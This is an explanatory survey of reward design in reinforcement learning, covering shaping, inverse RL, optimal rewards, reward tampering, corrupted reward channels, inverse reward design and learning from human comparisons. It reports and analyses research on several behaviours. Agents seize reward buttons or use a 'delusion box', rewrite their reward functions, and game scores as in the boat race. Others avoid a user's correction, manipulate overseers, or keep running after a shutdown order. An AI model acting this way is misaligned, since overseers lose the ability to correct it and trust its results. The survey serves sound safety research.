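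Designers still use bonuses without this guarantee, and some now have language models write them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards in its experiments do not have the potential-based form. A bonus the agent can earn on every step may make it worthwhile to delay, and even a bonus it can earn only once may change which route is best.

Attempts to extend the theorem have had mixed success. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the theorem still holds when the potential changes over time. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based one in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. Many current methods revise the bonus as the learner improves. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping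 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bahrpeyma regards the relation between the speed of these revisions and the stability of learning as unresolved.

### The same goal, learned differently

Many different signals can thus serve one objective. Designers care which one they use because the learner doesn't start with the best policy, and the signal affects how it learns that policy.

On the repaired corridor, with a learning rate of 0.5 as before, the temporal-difference rule gives estimates of 0.225 for A and 0.75 for B after one walk, once the potentials are added back. The learner without a bonus needed two walks to reach these numbers, so the bonus saved one walk. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a large class of learners, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as using the potentials as the initial estimates of value, so the bonus acts as a hint about value even though it takes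 the form of a reward.

The best hint is the optimal value, 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Every step to the right then earns 0, turning back from B costs 0.19, and bumping into the wall costs 0.09. Each mistake brings an immediate penalty, so even an agent that considers only the next reward would find the way. Klassen points out that the optimal value of every state in the new problem is 0, which makes learning easy. A designer who already knew the original problem's optimal values would have little need for learning, but a rough guess can also help. In a Brown University lecture (2024), the suggested potential for a pole on a cart decreases as the pole tips, so the agent learns that tipping is bad before the pole falls over.

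A poor hint can do harm during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids with a wall or a line of lava in the way. The agents saw only a small patch of the grid around them. One potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, and another measured the shortest path that avoided obstacles. In the lava grids, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents with no bonus. The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

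The theorem helps to explain the deaths. Lava ends the episode, so its potential had to be 0, while both potentials were negative elsewhere away from the goal. For an agent halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Lava is never the best choice over a whole episode, because the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, and only success earns the task reward. But an agent early in training responds to the rewards of single steps and short stretches. Even with the shortest-path potential, some agents with the narrower view got stuck in loops in the grids with a wall and never learned.

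Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that, as in the first bicycle experiments, rewarded progress toward the goal but did not penalize moving away from it. None of the 20 agents that received it learned the task. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth about 2, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

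If many rewards lead to the same best policy, someone who sees only the policy can't tell which reward produced it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell faced this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning starts with good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. It can be used to learn a skill from an expert who can't write down what makes a performance good, or to find out what an animal is optimising.

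Suppose an observer watches someone in the corridor who always goes right. To keep things simple, the observer considers only rewards that give some number b for entering B and some number c for entering C. Bellman's equation shows that always going right is optimal whenever

−0.9c ≤ b ≤ 0.21c

Above the upper limit, looping yields more reward than finishing. Below the lower limit, crossing B is so unpleasant that staying in A is better. The observer can rule out negative values of c, but c could still be 1 or 1,000, and the person could mildly like B or strongly dislike it.

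Setting both numbers to 0 also satisfies the condition. If every reward is 0, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Ng and Russell therefore chose among the candidates by preferring a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The lecture notes in IISc's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* list this rule among several such secondary objectives. The rule excludes the all-zero reward, but it is a convention, since a person walks to the right whether they prefer C slightly or strongly.

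The choice of inferred reward matters when that reward is used in a different environment. A penalty of 1 for every step to the left also makes always going right the best policy. But in a mirror-image corridor with C on the left, an agent with that penalty would stay against the right-hand wall forever. Watching the same person in both corridors would rule the penalty out. Researchers have found more generally that behaviour from several tasks leaves less ambiguity than behaviour from one.

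Joar Skalse and colleagues mapped the remaining ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). For each kind of data, including people's comparisons between courses of action, they asked which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, even with an unlimited amount of it. They then asked which changes would make no difference to the reward's intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if every change that leaves the data the same also makes no difference to that use.

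Imperfect behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour. Under Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 0.1, a person in B goes right about 87% of the time. An observer who knows the temperature can infer that going right is worth 0.19 more than going left. But a potential-based bonus lowers the worth of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the difference stays at 0.19 and the observer can't detect the bonus from the behaviour. This doesn't matter if the inferred reward is used only to compute a best policy, because the bonus doesn't change the best policy either.

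All of this assumes that the observer knows how the person's choices depend on reward. If someone keeps walking into a wall because the lights are off, an algorithm that treats the behaviour as optimal will infer that the person finds walking into the wall rewarding.

### Rewards for limited learners

The shaping theorem ensures that shaping doesn't change the best policy, but this is of little use to a learner that will never find that policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached this problem through evolution. An animal's fitness depends on its whole life, but the animal learns from food, pain and other events within that life. They therefore separated the fitness function, which evaluates a whole life, from the reward function, which drives learning. The best reward function is the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness, whatever it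 rewards.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), brought the idea to engineering, with the designer's own measure of success in place of fitness. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states it as

R* = arg max E[U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩], over all R in a set of candidates

Here G(R) is an agent that learns or plans with the reward R, M is its environment, h is the resulting history, and U is the designer's score for h. The designer's own reward can be one of the candidates, so the best candidate can never do worse than that reward. Sorg argues that the best candidate can do better when the agent is "bounded", meaning it has too little time, memory or planning ability to achieve the best result with the designer's reward.

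An agent in the corridor that looks only one step ahead is bounded in this sense. If only C brings a reward, the agent has no reason to leave A. With the flat bonus of 0.5 for entering B, it moves from A to B for the bonus and then from B to C, because the reward of 1 for entering C is more than the 0 it would get for going back. The same bonus keeps a far-sighted agent out of C forever, so whether a reward is good can depend on which agent is learning from it.

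Singh and colleagues demonstrated the idea in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty, a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so thirst affects it only indirectly. If fitness is also the reward, drinking itself gives no reward, and the agent has to discover that drinking lets it eat later. This is hard to discover because the agent may be thirsty again by the time it reaches the food. After a ten-step walk, it has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of still being able to eat.

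Each candidate reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and agents learned with many such functions. Agents did better with the best of these functions than with fitness as the reward. The best functions gave a lower reward for being both hungry and thirsty than for being hungry alone, although the two states count equally toward fitness. This suggests why evolution might produce an animal that finds thirst unpleasant in itself, without having to learn what water is good for.

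Sorg's dissertation reports a related experiment, called Fish-or-Bait, in more detail. An agent can eat worms where it finds them, or carry a worm past barriers and use it to catch a fish. The designer's score is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. The agent uses Q-learning, makes a random move a tenth of the time, and lives for between 1,000 and 50,000 steps. For each length of life, Sorg searched for the best reward by trying 39 values at each of three levels of hunger. For comparison, he rewarded other agents with the designer's scores plus whatever constant worked best.

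With the designer's scores as the reward, the agents took up fishing only if they had about 40,000 steps to live. With the best reward, they took it up in lives of 26,000 steps or more, and in the longest lives they finished about 450 points ahead, averaged over 200 runs. For lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward heavily penalised eating fish, which the designer valued most. The agent could have learned to fish but would have had too little time left to benefit, so it did better with a reward that discouraged it from trying. In longer lives, the best reward penalised eating worms, so that the agent would carry them to the fish. These results did not come from adding a potential-based bonus to the designer's scores, since the best rewards reversed the designer's preferences.

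These are small artificial worlds, and the search for good rewards took a lot of computation. With 39 possible reward values for each of three hunger levels, there are 59,319 reward functions, and a designer with enough computing power to search them might have used it to give the agent more practice instead. In *Strong Mitigation* (2012), Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier results "weak mitigation" because they show that good rewards exist for limited agents but leave out the computation needed to find them. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh proposed a method that needs less computation because it adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's one life.

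### How experts choose rewards

In practice, people usually adjust a reward by hand, train the agent, look at the result and adjust the reward again. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using Hungry-Thirsty as the test case. In computational experiments, they found that a reward function can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, so it works well with that learner and worse with another. They then watched experts design rewards under conditions that resembled their normal work, and saw the same overfitting.

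Sorg argues that the best reward for a limited agent depends on its limits, so a reward tuned for one learner may be wrong for another. He keeps the designer's score separate from the reward he is adjusting. But someone who tunes a reward by trial and error may start to treat the result as the definition of the task, and give it to a learner it doesn't suit.

Booth and colleagues also found a mistake that no choice of learner would fix. The experts typically judged how good or bad each situation was by itself, whereas the learner maximises the sum of rewards over time. Suppose a designer assigns −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 to being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 to not being hungry. These rewards rank the situations sensibly, but if the food is five steps from the water, the agent's best policy is never to eat. It earns about 0.5 per step by staying at the water and drinking. Even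 a successful trip to the food earns less, at about 0.4 per step. The agent gets 2.5 on the way there, about 10 while it eats, −5 on the thirsty walk back and 0.5 for the drink, which adds up to about 8 over 21 steps.

### Two roles for one number

Sorg observes that a single reward function normally has two roles. It defines the task, so that people can judge how well an agent is doing, and it guides the agent's learning. One function can fill both roles if the learner can find the best policy. A potential-based bonus lets the designer change the guidance without changing the task. For a more limited learner, the best guidance may define the task poorly, as with the penalty for eating fish.

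So designers should not judge an agent by the reward they train it with. In the corridor with the flat bonus, looping earns 2.63 and walking to C earns 1.4, so the agent's training return would rise as it stopped reaching C, while its return under the original reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.

Sorg describes the guiding reward as the agent's own goal, which the designer can set differently from their own. His formula doesn't require this interpretation. It evaluates a reward only by the history that results from it, so it would give the same answer if the reward were a reinforcer in Skinner's sense and the agent had no goals at all. The experiments therefore show that a reward that trains a system well can differ from the measure of its success, but they don't show that the system adopts that reward as its goal.

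Separating the training reward from the designer's measure of the goal also leaves open whether that measure is right. Sorg assumes that designers understand their preferences but acknowledges that in practice they often don't. His example is a self-driving car whose designer rewards it for arriving and punishes it for crashing. The car drives on the shoulder of the road because the designer didn't think to include that in the score.

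## Reward as a measurement that can be wrong, 2000 to 2018

The car on the shoulder exploits a gap in its designer's scoring rule. A more capable agent could also raise its score by tampering with the device that does the scoring. Theorists first studied this possibility using an idealised agent that nobody can build.

### An agent with a reward channel

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner for any environment that a computer could simulate. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward as input. Its hypotheses about the world are all the programs that would have produced its inputs so far, given its actions. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted total of future rewards. No computer can carry out this calculation, but theorists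 can use the definition to study what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a case in which AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. As long as only the programmers press the button, two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well: reward follows their approval, or reward follows the button. The hypotheses make different predictions only if AIXI takes control of the button.

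*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) argues that an agent that weighs such hypotheses by their probability would benefit from an experiment. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, pressing the button would earn 1, and the agent gives the button hypothesis a probability of only 10%. With 1,000 steps left, a one-step test risks losing 0.5 for a 10% chance of gaining an extra 0.5 on each of the remaining 999 steps, so the expected gain is about 50. The test is worthwhile unless failure brings a much larger loss, for instance because the programmers switch the agent off. The paper instead proposes a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst of the hypotheses it finds plausible. For that agent, seizing the button is worth no more than it would be under the approval hypothesis, which is presumably little.

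AIXI's definition counts only the rewards that arrive, so an AIXI that controls its own reward button satisfies the definition perfectly. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's 2005 book discusses the possibility that an advanced AI might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argued that AIXI would seek power whatever form of reward its creators chose, and extended its definition to other utility functions. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶, far more than it can get from anything else in the grid.

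Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading, after 1954 experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. The argument about AIXI concerns any agent that chooses actions to maximise incoming reward. It does not show whether trained networks are such agents. Experiments on language models began to test that question in 2024.

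### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, replaced the button with a more general device, a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent can send the box a program that alters the world's output before it reaches the agent. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different things.

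| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The rewards in its input | Sets every reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
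| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Avoids relying on it |

For the reward maximiser, Ring and Orseau worked out how sure the agent must be that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The first figure exceeds the second when

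P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent will use the box once P passes two thirds, if not sooner. At 0.9 per step, the threshold rises to 91%. A higher reward for honest work therefore delays the agent's use of the box but doesn't prevent it.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward channel to take over, but it still uses the box because its goal is a fixed function of what it observes, and the box can supply the right observations. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it would learn nothing new about the outside world from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But it avoids the problem because it has no task that a box could fake, and most designers want an agent to perform a particular task.

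Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case where the overwritten agent would get no reward, the reward maximiser's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive unaltered. The reward maximiser can use the delusion box to get the maximum reward at every step as long as its code stays intact, so it only needs to protect its code. They present these claims as "statements" with supporting arguments, not all of them as theorems.

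### Present and future reward functions

An agent that predicts a change to its reward function could judge the result by the new function or by the one it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the second option to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. If Rₜ is the reward function in the device at step t and R₀ is the one in it now, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums:

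Future readings: R₀(s₀) + γR₁(s₁) + γ²R₂(s₂) + …

Present function: R₀(s₀) + γR₀(s₁) + γ²R₀(s₂) + …

Suppose room A of the corridor contains a switch. Pressing it takes one step, gives no reward, and changes the reward function so that every later step gives a reward of 10. Entering C still ends the episode, and the discount is still 0.9.

| Plan from room A | Worth by future readings | Worth by the present function |
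|---|---|---|
| Walk to C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Press the switch, then walk to C | 17.1 | 0.81 |
| Press the switch, then stand still | 90 | 0 |

The agent that maximises future readings presses the switch and stands still. The agent that uses its present function walks to C. Both agents predict that pressing the switch would produce a stream of tens, but the present function gives credit only for entering C, so the tens would add nothing to the second agent's score.

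This solution has a drawback if the present function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other squares that directly change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximises future readings makes both rewards positive and collects everything.

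An agent that uses its present reward function leaves those two squares alone, but whether it avoids the user depends on how it plans. If it accounts for how a corrected function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow the present function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. The designer must therefore choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it.

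Everitt and colleagues show that the second kind of agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only the state of the world. The first condition fails if people can read the function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

A fixed reward function can still receive false inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has the same weakness. In principle, a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input could give reward only for the steps of a policy that does the task, but a designer who knew that policy could program it directly.

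Bill Hibbard addresses this problem in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw inputs. A car with a good model would still place itself in the wrong street, whatever its receiver showed. This works only if the model is accurate, a requirement Hibbard accepts because an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail. His example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must also interpret the model correctly, or the agent may reach beliefs that the function wrongly counts as success.

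### The boat race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program they had trained on the video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but it gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

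The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, much as the flat bonus for entering B made it best never to enter C.

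The boat race is a case of specification gaming, which means earning a high reward through an unintended solution to the task. The boat hit the targets, and the game counted them correctly. Reward tampering, by contrast, means interfering with the process that produces or records the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts its score.

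The two failures need different remedies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that an agent exploiting a badly chosen reward needs a better reward, whereas an agent manipulating the measurement needs a design that keeps it from controlling its reward signal. Present-function planning would not have helped in the boat race. An agent that scored predicted futures with the game's original rules would still have gone to the lagoon, because those rules award points for targets.

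Some cases are harder to classify. In the corridor with the faulty sensor, the agent collects a false reward by hitting the wall. Under Everitt and colleagues' definitions, this is gaming because the agent did not cause the fault. If it had loosened a wire to create the fault, it would have tampered. They also point out that the mathematics of a Markov decision process alone is not enough to identify tampering with the reward function. Someone has to say which part of the environment is the reward function and which influences on it are legitimate. If the user's square in the rocks-and-diamonds grid were just another square, avoiding it would not count as tampering.

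### Reward as evidence

An agent has less reason to seize its reward channel if it treats the reward it receives as evidence about what to do. Daniel Dewey made an early proposal of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011), on the grounds that maximising reward does not match human goals. His agent has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities as it learns. For each possible future history h, it averages the candidate utilities with the probabilities they would have if h came about:

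best action = arg max over a of Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

The essay *value learners and wireheading* illustrates such an agent with a drone that can bring someone a sandwich at work or at home. It objects that some updating rules would still produce behaviour like wireheading. Suppose the person is at work, and the drone reaches the office only 60% of the time but always reaches the house. Delivering to the office then has an expected utility of 0.6. If the drone can send itself a message saying "I'm at home", and its updating rule treats every message as true, it can raise its expected utility to 1 by sending the message and delivering to the house. It gains nothing by this if the rule ignores messages the drone sent itself. In Dewey's formula, P(U | h) has to distinguish those messages from the person's own.

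Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the view of reward as evidence more fully in 2016. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot infers the function from the person's actions, and the person may choose actions that teach it well even if they aren't the quickest way to do the job. A robot that understands the game learns nothing about the person's wishes by pressing its own reward button, because it knows the person didn't press it.

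In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues show that, under conditions similar to those for present-function planning, an agent of this type has an incentive to influence the information people give it only to make that information more revealing. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that knows it can trust the user's correction goes to the user as soon as possible. This incentive is much better than an incentive to seize a button, but it can still lead to harm, since the agent might, for example, interrogate the user by force.

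### What corrupted readings can hide

The evidence reading helps only if the agent can tell good evidence from bad. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how far this is possible. Their model gives each state s a true reward and a corruption function Cₛ that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = Cₛ(true reward(s))

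The agent sees the observed rewards, but its performance depends on the true ones. The model covers broken sensors, tampering and the boat race, where the true reward in the lagoon is 0.

One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Either both readings are right, or both are wrong and the true rewards are reversed. The robot gets the same readings in either case. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower and the rest in the kitchen, its average true reward per step is p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. It can therefore guarantee an average of no more than 0.5, although a robot that knew which case it was in would always earn 1.

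Everitt and colleagues generalise this into an impossibility theorem. Every combination of true rewards and corruption has a counterpart that produces the same observations but in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x. A policy that does well in one therefore does badly in the other. If the corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy.

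They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between readings and truth. A stronger result holds under easier conditions, in which the agent can reach and stay in any state, many states have high true rewards, and only a few are corrupt. Even then, an agent that uses readings purely as evidence and maximises expected true reward can do almost as badly as possible. If ten states might be corrupt and at most two are, its long-run shortfall can be 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

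The agent visits all ten states and settles in the one where its prior beliefs and the readings suggest the highest true reward. In another world with the same readings, that state could have the lowest true reward and a state with a poor reading could have the highest. The agent can't find out which world it is in by making more visits. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that such agents usually fail. Under the agent's own beliefs, no other policy has a higher expected true reward.

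Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that an ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only by being in that state. If a robot gets a false reading in the shower, it has nothing to check that reading against. If it can also ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, it gets evidence that is unaffected by the corruption in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones. With one corrupt place, a majority vote among three places is enough, but it would not help if people everywhere made the same mistake.

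Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does not always meet this condition, because people's actions mainly reveal what they think of nearby states. In one of the paper's examples, the robot sees a person who always appears to be trying to stay in a certain state but leaves it half the time. The person may like the state and often fail to stay, or the robot may misperceive actions there while the person tries to leave and succeeds half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations. A robot that considers misperception unlikely will settle in that state, even if the person hates it. Everitt and colleagues concede that this example is much more contrived than the shower example, so these robots may be less vulnerable than ordinary reward maximisers.

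When better evidence is unavailable, an agent can limit the damage from corrupt reward readings by optimising less hard. It can choose at random among all the states with high readings instead of picking the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, this limits the long-run shortfall in true reward to about 0.06 per step.

### Inverse reward design and the lava

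The written reward function can also serve as evidence of what its designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that designers choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The paper considers limited designers, rather than the limited agents studied in earlier work on optimal rewards.

Suppose a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has in mind an environment M that contains dirt and grass. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Alice's true weights are w, but she writes down w̃. If φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes that w̃ produces in M, the probability that she writes w̃ is

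P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

The product w·φ̃ measures how good the resulting behaviour is by Alice's true standard. A higher β means that she is better at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the robot sees what Alice wrote. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards she might have written. Computing it is hard because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each of those rewards, so the researchers used approximations. One treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour in M.

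They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava, which Alice had not thought of. In the harder tests the robot had no label for lava and saw each square as a list of 50 numbers. The written reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava.

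Robots that took the written reward literally entered lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but not on lava, which registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava, while one that used inverse reward design went to the target, where the readings matched. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

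The formula alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose going round a lava square lowers the reward by 0.4 and the robot considers every lava weight from −1 to 1 equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward goes straight through. The researchers therefore had the robot plan for the worst of a sample of plausible weights, which in this example is close to −1. But a robot that plans this way also avoids unfamiliar things that Alice would like, such as a giant pot of gold.

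### The prior and the model of error

The idea that lava might be terrible comes entirely from the prior. In training, no route crosses lava, whatever reward Alice writes, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero, both in w·φ̃ and in Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading Alice's reward leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged. The method correctly infers that her reward gives no information about lava. With a prior that allowed only weights between 0 and 1, the robot would have gone straight through the lava.

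The prior must also include something close to the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only objectives that are weighted sums of features, and they note that if the robot saw each type of terrain as a colour code, probably no such sum would represent what Alice wants. More evidence would not then help, because the robot can only choose among the objectives in its prior.

A wrong β makes the robot rely too much or too little on the reward it is given. Suppose there are two possible objectives and Alice can write one of two rewards, each producing behaviour worth 1 under its matching objective and 0 under the other. With equal prior odds and β = 5, the robot assigns a 99.3% probability to her having written the right reward. If designers like Alice choose the wrong reward 30% of the time, β should be about 0.85 and that probability should be only 70%.

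Systematic mistakes are worse, because the model doesn't account for them. For example, the Hungry-Thirsty experts tended to judge each situation by itself, which can produce a reward under which the best policy is never to eat. Inverse reward design assumes that a written reward probably leads to good behaviour in training, so a robot given this reward would take never eating as a sign of what the designer wanted. A designer who watched the agent in training might notice the problem and rewrite the reward, so the assumption is safer after testing.

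The robot can't correct its model of the designer by experience alone. Everitt and colleagues observe in their 2019 paper that the robot never sees the true reward, so it can't check how people's words and actions depend on that reward. The designer has to supply that link. A robot that treats orders as evidence about what is valuable will normally obey an order to shut down, because the order suggests that carrying on would be bad. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that if the designer makes certain errors in the robot's set of possible reward functions, the robot loses this incentive and may carry on.

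Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with misspecified objectives. A robot that asks Alice about the unfamiliar squares doesn't have to guess why she left them out, though it must still assume something about how reliably she answers.

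## Reward inferred from human comparisons, 2017 to 2026

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) turned people's judgements into reward using a method that developers later used to train chatbots. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a reward function, such as scrambling an egg. Having a person score everything the agent does would be impractical, because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. They therefore trained a second network, a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and used its predictions as the reward.

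### Training on pairs of clips

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't compare them. The system discards pairs that the person can't compare.
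3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements so far.

The third step needs an assumption about how reward affects people's choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of predicted reward over the two clips, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)]

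If clip 1 scores 1 point more than clip 2, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so a person should prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If the person picks clip 1, training widens the gap a little. If they pick clip 2, training narrows it by more, because the choice was less expected. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

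Their best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. No reward function for backflips existed. The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. On eight standard robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons by people nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari video games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than a similar agent trained on the real score. The people judging Enduro tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, so their judgements worked as a shaping reward.

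In this method, reward is an estimate of people's preferences, and the agent learns from it as it would from any other signal. The estimate is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys. New comparisons during training let people correct the reward model as the agent's behaviour changed.

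The form of the reward model also affects what an agent can learn. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a Hopper robot that learned double backflips from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that took its earlier movements into account. An agent with a Markov reward failed to learn the task, because a reward based only on the latest step can't reflect how many times the robot has already turned.

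### What the comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If a reward model adds 10 to every step, the totals for two 25-step clips both rise by 250, and the predicted choices stay the same. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average zero because the comparisons could not determine their overall level.

In tasks like the corridor, where episodes can differ in length, the level affects which policy is best. An algorithm cannot learn which level a person had in mind from comparisons between clips of equal length, however many it is given. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks.

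The comparisons may also fail to show how large the rewards are. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with the higher total will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking.

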